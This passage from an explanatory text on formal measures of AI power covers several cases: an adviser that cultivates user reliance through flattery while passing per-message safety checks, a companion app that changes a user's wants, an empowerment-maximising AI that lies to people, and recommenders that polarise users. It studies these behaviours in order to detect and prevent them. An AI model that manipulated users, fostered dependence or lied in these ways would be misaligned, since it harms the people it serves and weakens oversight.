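Here δ (delta) is the rate at which reliance fades, and η (eta) is how strongly the message builds it. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η, while a plain answer may have an η of zero. The factor 1 − ε is the room left for reliance to grow. If reliance starts at zero and never fades, messages with an η of 0.1 raise it to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. If reliance also fades at a rate of 0.05, it levels off at η/(η + δ), which here is two-thirds.

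Oberman calls this loop the adviser's analogue of resource acquisition, because the adviser can use its present influence to gain more. The comparison is partly right, since reliance, like money, is a stock that an agent can build up by giving something up and then use later. But money can earn more money, whereas in this equation existing reliance makes further reliance harder to gain. A message that adds 0.1 when reliance is zero adds only 0.05 when it is 0.5. The adviser can't squander reliance either, because η is never negative, so in this model the newsletter that praised the mayor for six issues running could not have driven its readers away.

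The rule also ignores whether the advice is any good, because Oberman wants results that hold in the worst case. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of when this simplification is reasonable. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67 percent of the time and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the always-right one did no better, at 38 percent.

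The quality of advice seems to matter a great deal when people find out about mistakes and very little otherwise. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance tended to start high and fall with evidence of errors, while in Oberman's examples it starts at zero and climbs. Five conversations are too few to show what happens over a year, though, and *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) found that people's use of chatbots to settle personal questions rose over time. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion in the experiments, which fits the idea that some messages persuade through something other than their content.

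### Two measures of power

Oberman measures the adviser's power against the person's default course, which is how often each state and action would occur without the adviser, with later rounds counting for less. The adviser's power is the furthest it could move events from this course through its messages. The distance is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities of any event under the two courses. The treasurer would never pay an unchecked invoice by default, but with a reliance of 0.3 the adviser can get her to do so 30 percent of the time, so its power is 0.3. If she ignored it, its power would be zero. The measure doesn't distinguish harm from help, so an adviser that could ruin the company's accounts may have the same power as one that could rescue them. That is reasonable for a measure of how much is at stake if the adviser turns out to be dangerous.

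The person's power is what she can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

guaranteed value = max over her plans, min over the adviser's messages, of the value she gets

The treasurer picks the plan that best serves her goal when the adviser sends the messages that would hurt it most. Suppose she values each checked invoice at 1 and each unchecked one at 0. Her best plan is to check them all, and the worst advice is to check none, so with a reliance of 0.3 she can guarantee 0.7 a day. Oberman defines her power as the collection of these guaranteed values, one for each goal she might have.

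In Stavrianos's games, the chess player with the terrible opening kept all her power because his measure assumed she would make the best possible reply. Oberman also assumes the person chooses her best plan, but she carries it out only when she isn't following advice. Relying on advice can therefore lower her power, however good her plan is.

Neither measure needs a probability distribution over goals. Oberman regards that requirement as the weak point of POWER. He also objects that POWER mixes control with luck. We saw that an agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2 under independent rewards, although it controls nothing. These measures assign zero to an adviser whose messages have no effect.

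### More for the adviser, less for the person

Oberman proves that raising reliance never reduces the range of courses the adviser can bring about and never increases anything the person can guarantee. The proof works by showing that an adviser with higher reliance can imitate one with lower reliance. For example, an adviser with a reliance of 0.5 can get the same results as one with a reliance of 0.2 by sending the other adviser's messages 40 percent of the time and recommending what the person was going to do anyway the rest of the time. Since 40 percent of 0.5 is 0.2, the person behaves exactly as she would have with the lower reliance. The adviser can therefore do everything it could before, and it can use the remaining 0.3 to try to do more.

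This requires that the adviser can always recommend whatever the person could do on her own, an assumption that Oberman calls Echo. He gives a simple counterexample in which Echo fails. A person can do A or B, and the adviser's goal is for her to do A. She would do A if left alone, but the only message the adviser can send is "do B". The more she relies on the adviser, the less likely she is to do A. Echo is realistic for a language model that can write any text up to some length, but a pop-up that can only offer two buttons might violate it.

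Echo also matters for the person's side of the result. If the adviser can recommend anything she could do, it can recommend the worst of her options, so relying on it more can't improve her worst case. Suppose instead that the adviser's only possible message directed her to a repair that was better than anything she could do unaided. Her guaranteed value would then rise with her reliance.

Even under Echo, an adviser won't necessarily seek more reliance, since it may do better when the person still uses their own judgment. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that plans around its human partner's trust while they clear a table together. The robot first moves low-risk objects to build trust, but it sometimes fails on purpose to reduce trust when this helps the team, which under Echo means choosing less power than it could have.

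The person can lose much more than her reliance suggests. Oberman shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the person loses at most ε/(1 − γ)² in guaranteed value, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the most anyone could get is 10, and a reliance of 0.05 allows a loss of up to 5. The treasurer would lose only 0.5, because an unchecked invoice in this example affects only one day. Losses are larger when following bad advice once leaves someone worse off for a long time, as it might if the unchecked invoice emptied the account.

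### When cultivating reliance pays

To work out whether an adviser would try to build reliance, Oberman considers one whose reward is the user's approval. In each round, the adviser can either answer as helpfully as possible or send a message that cultivates reliance. The cultivating message is slightly less useful, so it lowers immediate approval by c. But a user who relies on the adviser second-guesses it less and rates it higher, which adds αε to its approval in every round, where α (alpha) is the strength of this effect.

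From a reliance of zero, one cultivating message costs c now and adds αη to approval in the next round, with the gain fading at the rate δ after that. The discounted gains add up to αηγ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). Setting this equal to c gives the discount factor at which cultivation breaks even:

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

The adviser does best to answer every time unless γ is above γ*, in which case it does better to cultivate reliance some of the time. This resembles the earlier choice between asking the treasurer for money immediately and first spending ten steps gaining her confidence.

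In Oberman's first numerical case, c and η are both 0.1, α is 1 and reliance never fades, so the threshold for γ is 0.5. With γ at 0.45, the adviser never cultivates. With γ at 0.55, a first cultivating message costs 0.1 and adds about 0.122 to later approval. A second adds 0.110, because reliance has less room to grow. A third would add only 0.099, so the adviser stops after two, with reliance at 0.19. His formulas give these results for more patient advisers.

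| Discount factor | Cultivating messages | Final reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 21 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 44 | 0.99 |

If reliance doesn't fade, the adviser cultivates it only at the start and gives helpful answers from then on. A tester who looked only at the later answers would find nothing wrong with them, though by then the person may be following nearly everything the adviser says. If reliance fades, the adviser may have to keep cultivating it. For example, when η is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and γ is 0.9, the adviser cultivates forever and reliance approaches two-thirds.

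In the second case, η is 0.01, so each message builds reliance ten times more slowly and the threshold rises to about 0.909. The discount factor is 0.95, but the relationship is now split into separate sessions, and reliance returns to zero after each one. A cultivating message at the start of a 15-round session adds about 0.097 to the adviser's reward over the 14 later rounds, just under the 0.1 the adviser gives up by sending it. In a 16-round session, it adds about 0.102. The best adviser therefore never cultivates in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones.

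The adviser has an incentive to cultivate reliance once a session lasts 16 rounds, but at that length it uses only its opening message to do so. A second cultivating message would leave just 14 rounds to benefit from the added reliance, which is too few to make it worthwhile. Reliance therefore reaches only 0.01. If the relationship never ended, the same adviser would send 64 cultivating messages and bring reliance to about 0.47. Beyond 16 rounds, the length of the relationship determines how much power the adviser acquires.

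Oberman concludes that a single check at launch can't limit later losses. He finds that a fixed outside cap on reliance limits what the person can lose from then on, and that frequent enough resets remove the adviser's reason to cultivate reliance. Neither the cap nor the resets undo what the advice has already caused.

### One goal is enough

Turner and colleagues' theorems concern most arrangements of rewards, and Thorstad objected that an agent acts on the values it actually has. Oberman avoids this objection by working out what pursuing one narrow goal, approval, requires, without claiming that most goals would lead an adviser to seek power. A result about approval is more useful for assessing a chatbot trained on user ratings than a result about all possible goals.

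This result depends on the assumption that reliance raises approval. If α, the effect of reliance on approval, is zero, the threshold rises to 1, and no adviser with a discount factor below 1 cultivates reliance. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, as we would expect if α were positive, but this doesn't show that reliance caused the higher ratings.

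The adviser in these calculations wants reliance because reliant users give better ratings. The ability to direct what they do is a by-product that it has no use for. An agent that wanted the treasurer's money would have a more direct reason to seek her reliance, since the more she relied on it, the more likely she would be to follow its instruction to pay. The calculation would be similar, with the expected payments replacing the extra approval.

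### Harmless messages and kind advisers

A single message can change the person's behaviour in that round by at most her current reliance. A safety check that allows each message that much effect will therefore pass every message, even as reliance rises from 0.01 to 0.9.

A stricter limit on each message wouldn't solve the problem, because a message can build reliance without changing what the person does that day. Suppose the adviser tells the treasurer that she has an excellent eye for detail, that she should check today's invoice as she planned, and that it would love to see tomorrow's first. She checks the invoice, as she would have anyway. Oberman points out that a test for changes in behaviour will miss such a message wherever the limit is set. However, the message does count as power-seeking if we apply Turner and colleagues' comparison between actions to Oberman's measure of power,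 because it leaves the adviser with more power than a plain answer would. A tester would have to track reliance itself to detect this.

Oberman also considers an adviser that recommends only what the person was already going to do. With a reliance of 0.4, the treasurer still checks every invoice and gets the full value of 1 a day, but she can guarantee only 0.6, because the adviser could start telling her to skip the checks. In his overall index of disempowerment, a credit of 0.4 for the adviser's good behaviour cancels the loss of 0.4, so the index is zero even though the adviser's power is still 0.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* makes a similar point, that a master with an unusually kind disposition is still a master.

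Li and Dennis's measure gives the same result for the kind adviser, but it assigns no power to an adviser that is already telling the treasurer the most damaging lies it can. Oberman compares such an adviser with having no adviser at all, so it still has power under his measure. His measure is therefore better for detecting a deception already under way.

However, the kind adviser's power depends on Oberman's assumption that the person's reliance is fixed. The calculation of what she can guarantee doesn't allow her to stop listening when the advice turns bad. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments became less willing to follow an assistant that was always wrong when they got prompt feedback. The treasurer might likewise notice within a week if skipped checks led to missing money, in which case 0.6 understates what she can secure. If the losses took years to discover, 0.6 might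 be about right.

She can also lose power without the adviser cultivating anything. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who delegates more tasks to an AI when it performs better than she does and whose own skill decays when she doesn't practise. Over time she either reaches full skill and delegates nothing or loses her skill and delegates everything. With their default settings, someone exactly as skilled as the AI reaches full skill if she begins by delegating a little less than a third of her tasks, and loses her skill if she begins with a little more. The AI in this model has no goal. Oberman leaves out such decay and always compares the person with her unaided self at the start. If the treasurer forgot how to check an invoice, she could guarantee less even with zero reliance, and resetting her reliance would not restore the skill.

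### Where beliefs fit in

So far, the model has left out the treasurer's beliefs. She either follows the message or does what she would have done without it. A modeller can include beliefs by making them part of the state, as with POWER. Suppose a resident of the town has no opinion of the mayor and would never form one on her own. An adviser tells her every day that the mayor is honest, and her reliance is 0.1, so each message has a 10 percent chance of convincing her permanently. After 20 messages, the chance that she is convinced is 88 percent.

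With γ at 0.9, Oberman's definition gives this adviser a power of about 0.47. If each change of opinion lasted only a day, its power would be 0.09. So influence over a belief counts as power under this definition, even if she never acts on the belief, and it counts for more when the belief lasts. Once she is permanently convinced, the adviser's power over her drops to zero, because nothing it says can make any difference. POWER fell in the same situation for the same reason.

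But the resident takes on the opinion by deferring to the adviser, as the treasurer does when skipping a check. Oberman explicitly excludes a person who uses what the adviser says to form her own plan. For instance, a driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead, and take a third route that nobody suggested. Advice often works this way, and it influences beliefs in the ordinary sense.

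An example from economics shows how much the exclusion can matter. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. The investigation that gets him the most convictions points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones, or 60 percent of all defendants. When the result points to guilt, the judge rationally concludes that the chance of guilt is one-half, which is just enough for her to convict. Without the investigation, she would convict nobody.

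No fixed level of reliance gives the right answer in every case, because the judge responds to what each recommendation tells her about the defendant. If we set her reliance at zero because she never defers to the prosecutor, his power is also zero, even though he has raised the conviction rate from 0 to 60 percent. We could instead set it at 1, since Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that any persuasion of this kind is equivalent to a system of recommendations that the listener always follows. But then, in the model, the prosecutor could get everyone convicted by recommending conviction every time. In fact, the judge would learn nothing from such recommendations and would acquit everyone.

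Oberman briefly considers a person who can respond to the content of messages as well as comply with them. She can guarantee at least as much as someone who can't respond to content, since she can always ignore it. He leaves open whether her guarantee falls steadily as her reliance grows. The result is reassuring only about people who make the best possible use of what they read. A treasurer who studies a forged invoice and concludes that it is genuine also responds to its content, but she would have done better not to read it.

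Protecting people's measured power doesn't necessarily protect their beliefs either. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that AI systems should aim to increase human power, and it notes that such a system might strategically manipulate human beliefs to do so.

The model also keeps the person's goal fixed. Suppose that after months of conversation with the adviser, the treasurer relies on nobody but no longer cares whether anyone checks the invoices, because of those conversations. She pays them unchecked by her own choice. Her reliance is zero, so the adviser has no power over her by this measure. She has also lost nothing, judged by what she now wants.

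## Changing what people want

If an adviser talks a treasurer out of caring about invoices, so that she pays them unchecked, the adviser has no power over her by Oberman's measure. Political theorists have argued for decades about whether such cases involve power, and they do under the best-known definition these theorists have produced.

### What political theorists mean by power

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B in so far as A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep right has no power over them, since they keep right already. A policeman who diverts traffic into a side street does. Dahl measures the amount of power as the difference between two probabilities:

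M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

His example is a student called Jones, who has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at 1 percent, so M is zero. A threat to fail him raises it to 99 percent, so M is 0.98.

For the treasurer, M is 1, because she would never have paid an unchecked invoice without those conversations and now always does. M depends only on how much people's behaviour changes, so a threat, a false belief and a new desire count equally if they change behaviour equally. An adviser that changed the treasurer's wants by accident would also score the same as one that did so deliberately. If a resident comes to admire the mayor but does nothing differently, M is zero, unless the modeller counts something like her answer to an opinion poll as behaviour.

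Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), were more interested in choices that never come up. People with power can keep a community's decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating its values, myths and procedures. In an article the year before, they described a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal. Anyone who studied only the votes at that meeting would find no sign of the dean's power. A researcher could count it using Dahl's formula, but only if they knew what the professor would have said under a different dean.

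Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that power can stop complaints from forming by shaping what people want and what they think is possible. He drew on a study of Gary, Indiana, a steel town where air pollution took years to become a political issue, even though the dominant company hardly had to say anything about it. Under his original definition, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. A contented person's wants don't show this conflict, so Lukes had to distinguish her real interests from what she currently wants.

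The main objection is that somebody then has to decide what a person's real interests are. This is easy with air pollution, since people would presumably rather not breathe polluted air, but much harder with someone who says she is happy with her job, her marriage or her chatbot. An observer who insists that she has been wronged seems to be replacing her values with his own.

Lukes replied that she decides, and that her real interests are what she would choose if she had relative autonomy and, in particular, were free of A's power. In the book's second edition (2005), he conceded that any account of real interests depends on a framework that the investigator has to defend, and that power can serve people's interests as well as harm them.

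The original reply works best when the influence wears off. If the treasurer stopped talking to the adviser for six months and went back to checking invoices, that would be good evidence about what she wants when left alone. If she still didn't check them, it would be hard to tell whether she had sincerely changed her mind or the adviser had changed it permanently. Nobody forms wants without any influence, either. Her original wish to check invoices presumably came from an employer or an accountancy course.

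Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person dominates another if he can interfere with her choices at will, whether or not he does. On this account, we can say that she is dominated without deciding whether anyone has harmed her. An employee whose boss could sack him on a whim has to watch what he says, even if the boss never sacks anybody.

### Fitting these accounts to the formal model

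In a supplement to his paper, Oberman matches the accounts of Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, and Pettit to parts of his model. Dahl's "otherwise" corresponds to what would happen without the adviser, and the extent of the adviser's power corresponds to reliance. Bachrach and Baratz's idea of keeping options off the agenda corresponds to a fall in what the person can guarantee, before anyone contests a particular choice. Pettit's domination corresponds to high reliance, even if the adviser never exploits it.

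Lukes's account has no counterpart in the model because Oberman keeps the person's utility function (the numbers that represent what she wants) fixed. To include it, he would have to let the adviser's messages change that function. He describes someone who loses her guarantees as having her "goals intact and hands tied". Someone whose wants have changed can still act on her goals, but those goals are different.

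Oberman's model only partly matches the accounts of Dahl and of Bachrach and Baratz. Dahl's M is 1 for the treasurer, but the adviser's power in the model is zero, because in the model the treasurer departs from her default course only if she follows advice. Bachrach and Baratz count manipulating a community's values as one way to keep issues off the agenda, and a fall in guaranteed value can't represent that if everyone's wants are fixed. So the model covers only the parts of these two accounts that don't involve changing what people want.

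### A choir and an app

An example shows the effect of choosing a different standard. A retired woman can spend each Thursday evening at a choir or talking to a companion app. On a scale from 0 to 1, she values the choir at 0.8 and the app at 0.3, so she always goes to the choir. The app gets a reward of 1 for every Thursday she spends with it. Over some months of conversation with the app, she loses all interest in singing, and now values the choir at 0 and the app at 1. The choir still meets and she is still free to go, but she talks to the app every Thursday. Her reliance is zero because she isn't deferring to the app.

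For comparison, suppose another app gets the same result by having the choir shut down. The table gives values per evening and assumes that each app can use only its own method, and only once, with permanent effect. POWER is calculated as before, with independent rewards distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

| | At first | Choir closed | Wants changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best she could get, by her old wants | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
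| What she gets, by her old wants | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| What she gets, by her wants at the time | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Her POWER | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The app's reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The app's POWER | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Closing the choir makes her worse off on every row that concerns her, while changing what she wants makes her worse off on only one: the value of what she actually gets, judged by what she used to want.

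To find the loss of 0.5, a tester has to judge what she now does by her old wants. Judging what she could do by those wants doesn't reveal the loss, because she could still go to the choir, so the best she could get is still 0.8. Guaranteed value is measured this way, so it doesn't fall. Oberman's overall index of disempowerment doesn't rise either, because it uses the person's original wants as its standard but assumes that she acts on them.

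If the app had talked her out of a gambling habit, a tester who still judged by her old wants would count the recovery as a loss. The tester could instead use the wants she would have now if she had never used the app, which is a rough version of Lukes's reply. Nobody can observe those wants in one person, but an experiment could estimate the app's average effect by giving it to a random half of a large group and comparing what the two halves wanted a year later. The experiment would measure how far the app had changed people's wants, but not whether the change was good for them.

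Judged by her new wants, she is much better off, because an evening at the choir would now be worth 0 to her and she gets an evening worth 1 instead. If we judge each evening by the wants she had at the time, her satisfaction still rises from 0.8 to 1. This assumes that a 1 on her new scale means more than a 0.8 on her old one, which is hard to justify. A system trained to maximise satisfaction could therefore raise its score by changing her wants, while closing the choir would lower it.

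Her POWER is 2/3 with either set of wants, because it is an average over possible goals and does not depend on the one she actually has. She can still choose between the same outcomes, so her power by Tarsney's definitions is also unchanged, and her empowerment, the information-based measure, stays at 1 bit.

The app's reward rises from zero to the maximum, and Dahl's M is 1. Its POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2, as it did for the agent that permanently convinced a resident that the mayor was honest. If the app could switch her tastes back and forth, its POWER would stay at 2/3. Changing a desire therefore affects POWER in the same way as changing a belief, provided that the states and the possible moves between them are the same.

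None of these rows describes the situation before the app acts. If the app can change her wants at any time, then the worst it can do is already to reduce her to 0.3, measured by her old wants. That figure comes closest to Pettit's idea because it reflects what the app could do to her rather than what it has done. Calculating it requires a model of how conversation changes what she wants.

### Counting goals instead of wants

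Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if freedom meant only getting what you want, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell. Pettit later used the same argument. This is a reason to measure what a person could do under many possible goals rather than her current ones, so that nobody can raise her score just by making her easier to please.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build a measure of this kind and propose that AI systems should try to increase it. The AI never tries to work out what a person's actual goal is. It has a list of goals she might have, each one a set of states she might want to bring about, and a model of how she would act if she had each goal. Her power, in bits, is:

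power = log₂ Σ (probability that she attains the goal)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals on the list. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that a goal she can attain reliably counts for more than several she might attain by luck. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of k goals she picks has log₂ k bits.

A test of the idea used a small simulated world where a locked door kept a person from reaching parts of the map. The robot didn't know where she wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of her way.

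If an evening at the choir and an evening with the app are the only goals on the list, the retired woman has 1 bit of power at first, none if the choir closes, and still 1 bit if only her tastes change. An AI that maximised this measure would have a strong reason to keep the choir open. With Heitzig and Potham's settings, nothing it could do for one other person who already has a choice would make up for taking away her last one. It would also have no reason to change her tastes, which is an improvement on an AI that maximises her satisfaction. But it would have no reason to leave her tastes alone, so if it had some other aim, it could change them without lowering the measure.

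The measure does register habits, because in Heitzig and Potham's model a person sometimes acts on habit instead of pursuing her goal. Suppose the woman still loves singing, but the app has got her into the habit of opening it without thinking on half of all Thursdays, even when she wants to sing. If her goal is the choir, she now attains it with probability 1/2, and her power falls to log₂(1/4 + 1), or about 0.32 bits. She would lose as much if the choir cancelled half its rehearsals without warning. So the measure gives different results for a person who no longer wants to sing and one who wants to but never goes. In practice, a tester might find it very hard to tell the two apart.

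The follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives the formula from a list of requirements. One is that a person's power may depend only on how attainable her possible goals are, not on which goals they are. This makes the measure independent of what she currently wants. Another is that adding a goal she cannot attain must leave her power unchanged.

It also makes the measure depend heavily on how the modeller lists the goals. If the list includes eight kinds of evening with the app, one for each topic of conversation, and only one kind of evening at the choir, then closing the choir lowers her power from 3.17 bits to 3, a loss of 0.17 bits instead of a whole bit. The follow-up warns about this kind of distortion and offers an alternative in which every possible state counts as a goal. But the distortion then depends on how finely the modeller divides the states,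 as it did with the treasurer's moods.

It would be better to use that freedom to record her wants in the state. Suppose that, left to herself, she could decide both whether to keep loving singing and how to spend her Thursdays, giving her four attainable combinations, or 2 bits. If the app permanently removed her love of singing, only two combinations would remain, and she would lose 1 bit. Changing what she wants would then count against the app, because she might want to keep loving singing.

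The follow-up also considers a compromise in which the AI gradually learns what people want and gives more weight to their likely goals. This would probably make the AI more useful but bring back the problem that the measure avoids. If both goals have equal weight, closing the choir reduces the woman's measured power by 1 bit. Once the AI is 95 percent sure that she prefers the app, closing the choir reduces it by only 0.07 bits. An AI with the goal of closing the choir could change her wants first and then close it with almost no reduction in her measured power.

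### Why such an AI might mislead people

Heitzig and Potham list strategic manipulation of human beliefs among the possible results of maximising their measure of human power, because people act on what they expect others to do. In the model, the AI predicts a person's behaviour from her expectations, but it calculates her chances of attaining her goals from what it thinks other people will actually do. Spreading a false expectation would raise people's measured power if it led them to act in ways that help them attain more goals.

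For example, suppose two neighbours share a blocked ditch that takes two people to clear. Each can grow only one crop (0 bits) while the ditch is blocked, but any of four (2 bits) once it is clear. Each stays at home because she expects the other to. An AI falsely tells each of them that the other is already on her way, and both come out and clear the ditch.

In this case, the AI could do just as well by getting each neighbour to make a real promise. Heitzig and Potham expect such an AI to share information and make commitments, so it would not usually need to lie. They expect manipulation mainly where accurate beliefs lead people to act in ways that make everyone worse off. Suppose one person could clear the ditch alone, and each neighbour stays at home hoping the other will do it. Promises may not help, because each would be tempted to break hers. The AI could instead tell each neighbour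 that the other is watching from her window and will come out only if she does. Both would then dig, though the story could remain false for years.

The follow-up predicts this from the form of the measure, without a formal analysis. The experiment with the locked door involved only one person, so it couldn't have shown this behaviour. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's power overall. That seems too generous. The measure counts the crops the neighbours can grow but gives no separate weight to whether they understand their situation. The neighbours also come to depend on an AI that could stop telling the story or tell a different one.

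Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and how the AI's own model predicts they will behave. This should discourage the story about the neighbour at the window, but it would do nothing about a forged invoice or the woman's lost interest in singing. It might not even stop the simpler lie about the ditch, because once both neighbours have heard that the other is coming, both come, and each has correctly predicted what the other will do.

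## Incentive diagrams: finding a motive to change beliefs without measuring power

Heitzig and Potham's penalty is meant to outweigh an AI system's reasons for misleading people. Another approach is to look for those reasons directly, by mapping how the system's decisions affect its payoff. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gave a rule for finding them with causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what when an agent makes a decision. Researchers still use these diagrams, for example to study the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026).

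### Following the arrows

A causal influence diagram contains the agent's decisions, its payoffs and whatever other variables the modeller thinks matter. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. For the agent that writes to the treasurer, the main chain is:

message → treasurer's belief → transfer → payoff

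An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its payoff runs through its own influence on that variable. More exactly, Everitt and colleagues say there is such an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy:

expected payoff with X as it would be under decision d ≠ expected payoff

Only X changes in this comparison. The agent's actual decision stays the same, along with any effects that don't pass through X.

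Suppose the treasurer makes a transfer worth 1 to the agent with probability 0.6 if the agent sends its message about the invoice, and with probability 0.1 if it sends nothing. The agent's best choice is to send the message. If it sent the message but the treasurer's belief stayed what it would have been without it, the agent's expected payoff would fall from 0.6 to 0.1, so the agent has an incentive to influence her belief.

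Suppose instead that the company's software pays anyone whose message contains the word "invoice", whatever the treasurer thinks. The message still convinces her, but her belief no longer affects the payoff. The agent therefore has no incentive to influence her belief, even though its best message always changes what she believes. The definition excludes such side effects by design. It also excludes things the agent would like to change but can't, such as how gullible the treasurer was before they met.

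A diagram shows which variables affect which, without any numbers. It "admits" an incentive on a variable if some set of numbers that fits the arrows would produce one. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits this incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a payoff. A path doesn't guarantee an incentive, but if there is no such path, the agent has no incentive to influence the variable, whatever the numbers are.

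### A recommender that earns clicks

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses which posts to show someone. Its designers want it to suit her interests and get clicks, but they don't want it to manipulate her opinions so that she clicks more predictably. The relevant parts of the original design and of a proposed redesign look like this:

```
Original: the payoff is actual clicks
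posts ──> her later opinions ──> clicks
posts ──> clicks

Redesign: the payoff is predicted clicks
posts ──> her later opinions
posts ──> predicted clicks
model of her original opinions ──> predicted clicks
```

In the original design, the user's later opinions lie on a path from the posts to the payoff, so the diagram allows for an incentive to change them. For instance, an emotional person's clicks may be easier to predict, which would give the system a reason to show her posts that provoke strong emotions.

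In the redesign, a separately trained model predicts whether the user would have clicked on each post if she still held her original opinions, and these predicted clicks determine the system's reward. The posts can still change her opinions, but her later opinions don't affect the reward.

Suppose she clicks on 30 percent of local news posts and 10 percent of angry ones. After seeing ten angry posts, she becomes angrier and clicks on 60 percent of angry posts.

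| Payoff | 100 local news posts | 100 angry posts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 30 | 55 |
| Predicted clicks | 30 | 10 |

The system does better to make her angry when its payoff is actual clicks, but to show her local news when its payoff is predicted clicks. Using predicted clicks removes the incentive to change her opinions only if the predictions are based on the opinions she started with. A model trained on people who had already seen dozens of angry posts would predict a high click rate for angry posts, so the payoff would again include the effect of changing people's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own.

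### What the diagram adds to measures of power

An agent's POWER fell from 3/4 to 1/2 when it permanently convinced a resident that the mayor was honest, even though it wanted her to believe this. In the agent's incentive diagram, a path runs from its message to her opinion to the payoff. Her opinion would also be on the path if the agent wanted her to admire the mayor only so that she would donate money. Despite the word "instrumental", the rule covers beliefs that an agent wants for their own sake as well as beliefs it wants as a means to something else. It applies whether changing the belief gives the agent more options or fewer.

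The rule treats changes in what people want the same way. When the companion app made the retired woman lose interest in singing, her POWER and her empowerment stayed the same, but in a diagram, a path runs from the app's conversation through her taste for singing and her Thursday evenings to the app's reward. A modeller could draw that path before the app had talked to her.

But a diagram can't show how strong an incentive is. An agent that gains a penny by deceiving someone can have the same diagram as one that gains a million pounds. A diagram also doesn't show whether the influence is bad. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it has to do so to be useful.

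The rule also requires the modeller to know the agent's payoff. If someone mistakenly assumed that the agent writing to the town wanted newsletter subscriptions, they might draw a diagram with no path from opinions of the mayor to the payoff. This isn't much of a problem for a system that a company is about to train, because the designers choose the reward. But a trained system may have learned to pursue something else. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level. A diagram with the coin as the payoff would have misdescribed what the agent was doing.

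So someone who doesn't know a trained system's goal can't use the diagrams to test it. A tester who already knew that the agent wanted the town to think well of its mayor would have little need for a diagram to find that motive.

Ward and colleagues offer a partial way around this. They define what it means for an agent to intend an outcome, and prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that lie on a path from its decision to its payoff, the same condition that applies to incentives. They also give a version that doesn't mention the payoff, in which a tester guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. When a user told GPT-4 about a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, it told the user to get emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, so by this test, getting an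 ambulance there was one of the outcomes it had intended.

For the agent that writes to the town, a tester could make sure that residents would trust the mayor whatever the agent wrote, and see whether it stopped writing. But the tester would have to think to test that belief, be able to control it, and share the agent's understanding of what causes what. A simple version of the test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it, which, read naively, means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

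### A simulated recommender learns to polarise people

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) applied the diagrams to media recommenders and then simulated one to see whether it would act on the incentive. The usual model records what a person clicks on but not why, so they first added the person's hidden interests. In their example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because he saw his friends in the photos. The recommender's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics next. A diagram drawn from the records alone can't show this difference. With hidden interests included, the diagram has a path from one recommendation through those interests to later clicks.

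In the simulation, the recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It trained on five users, who began with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
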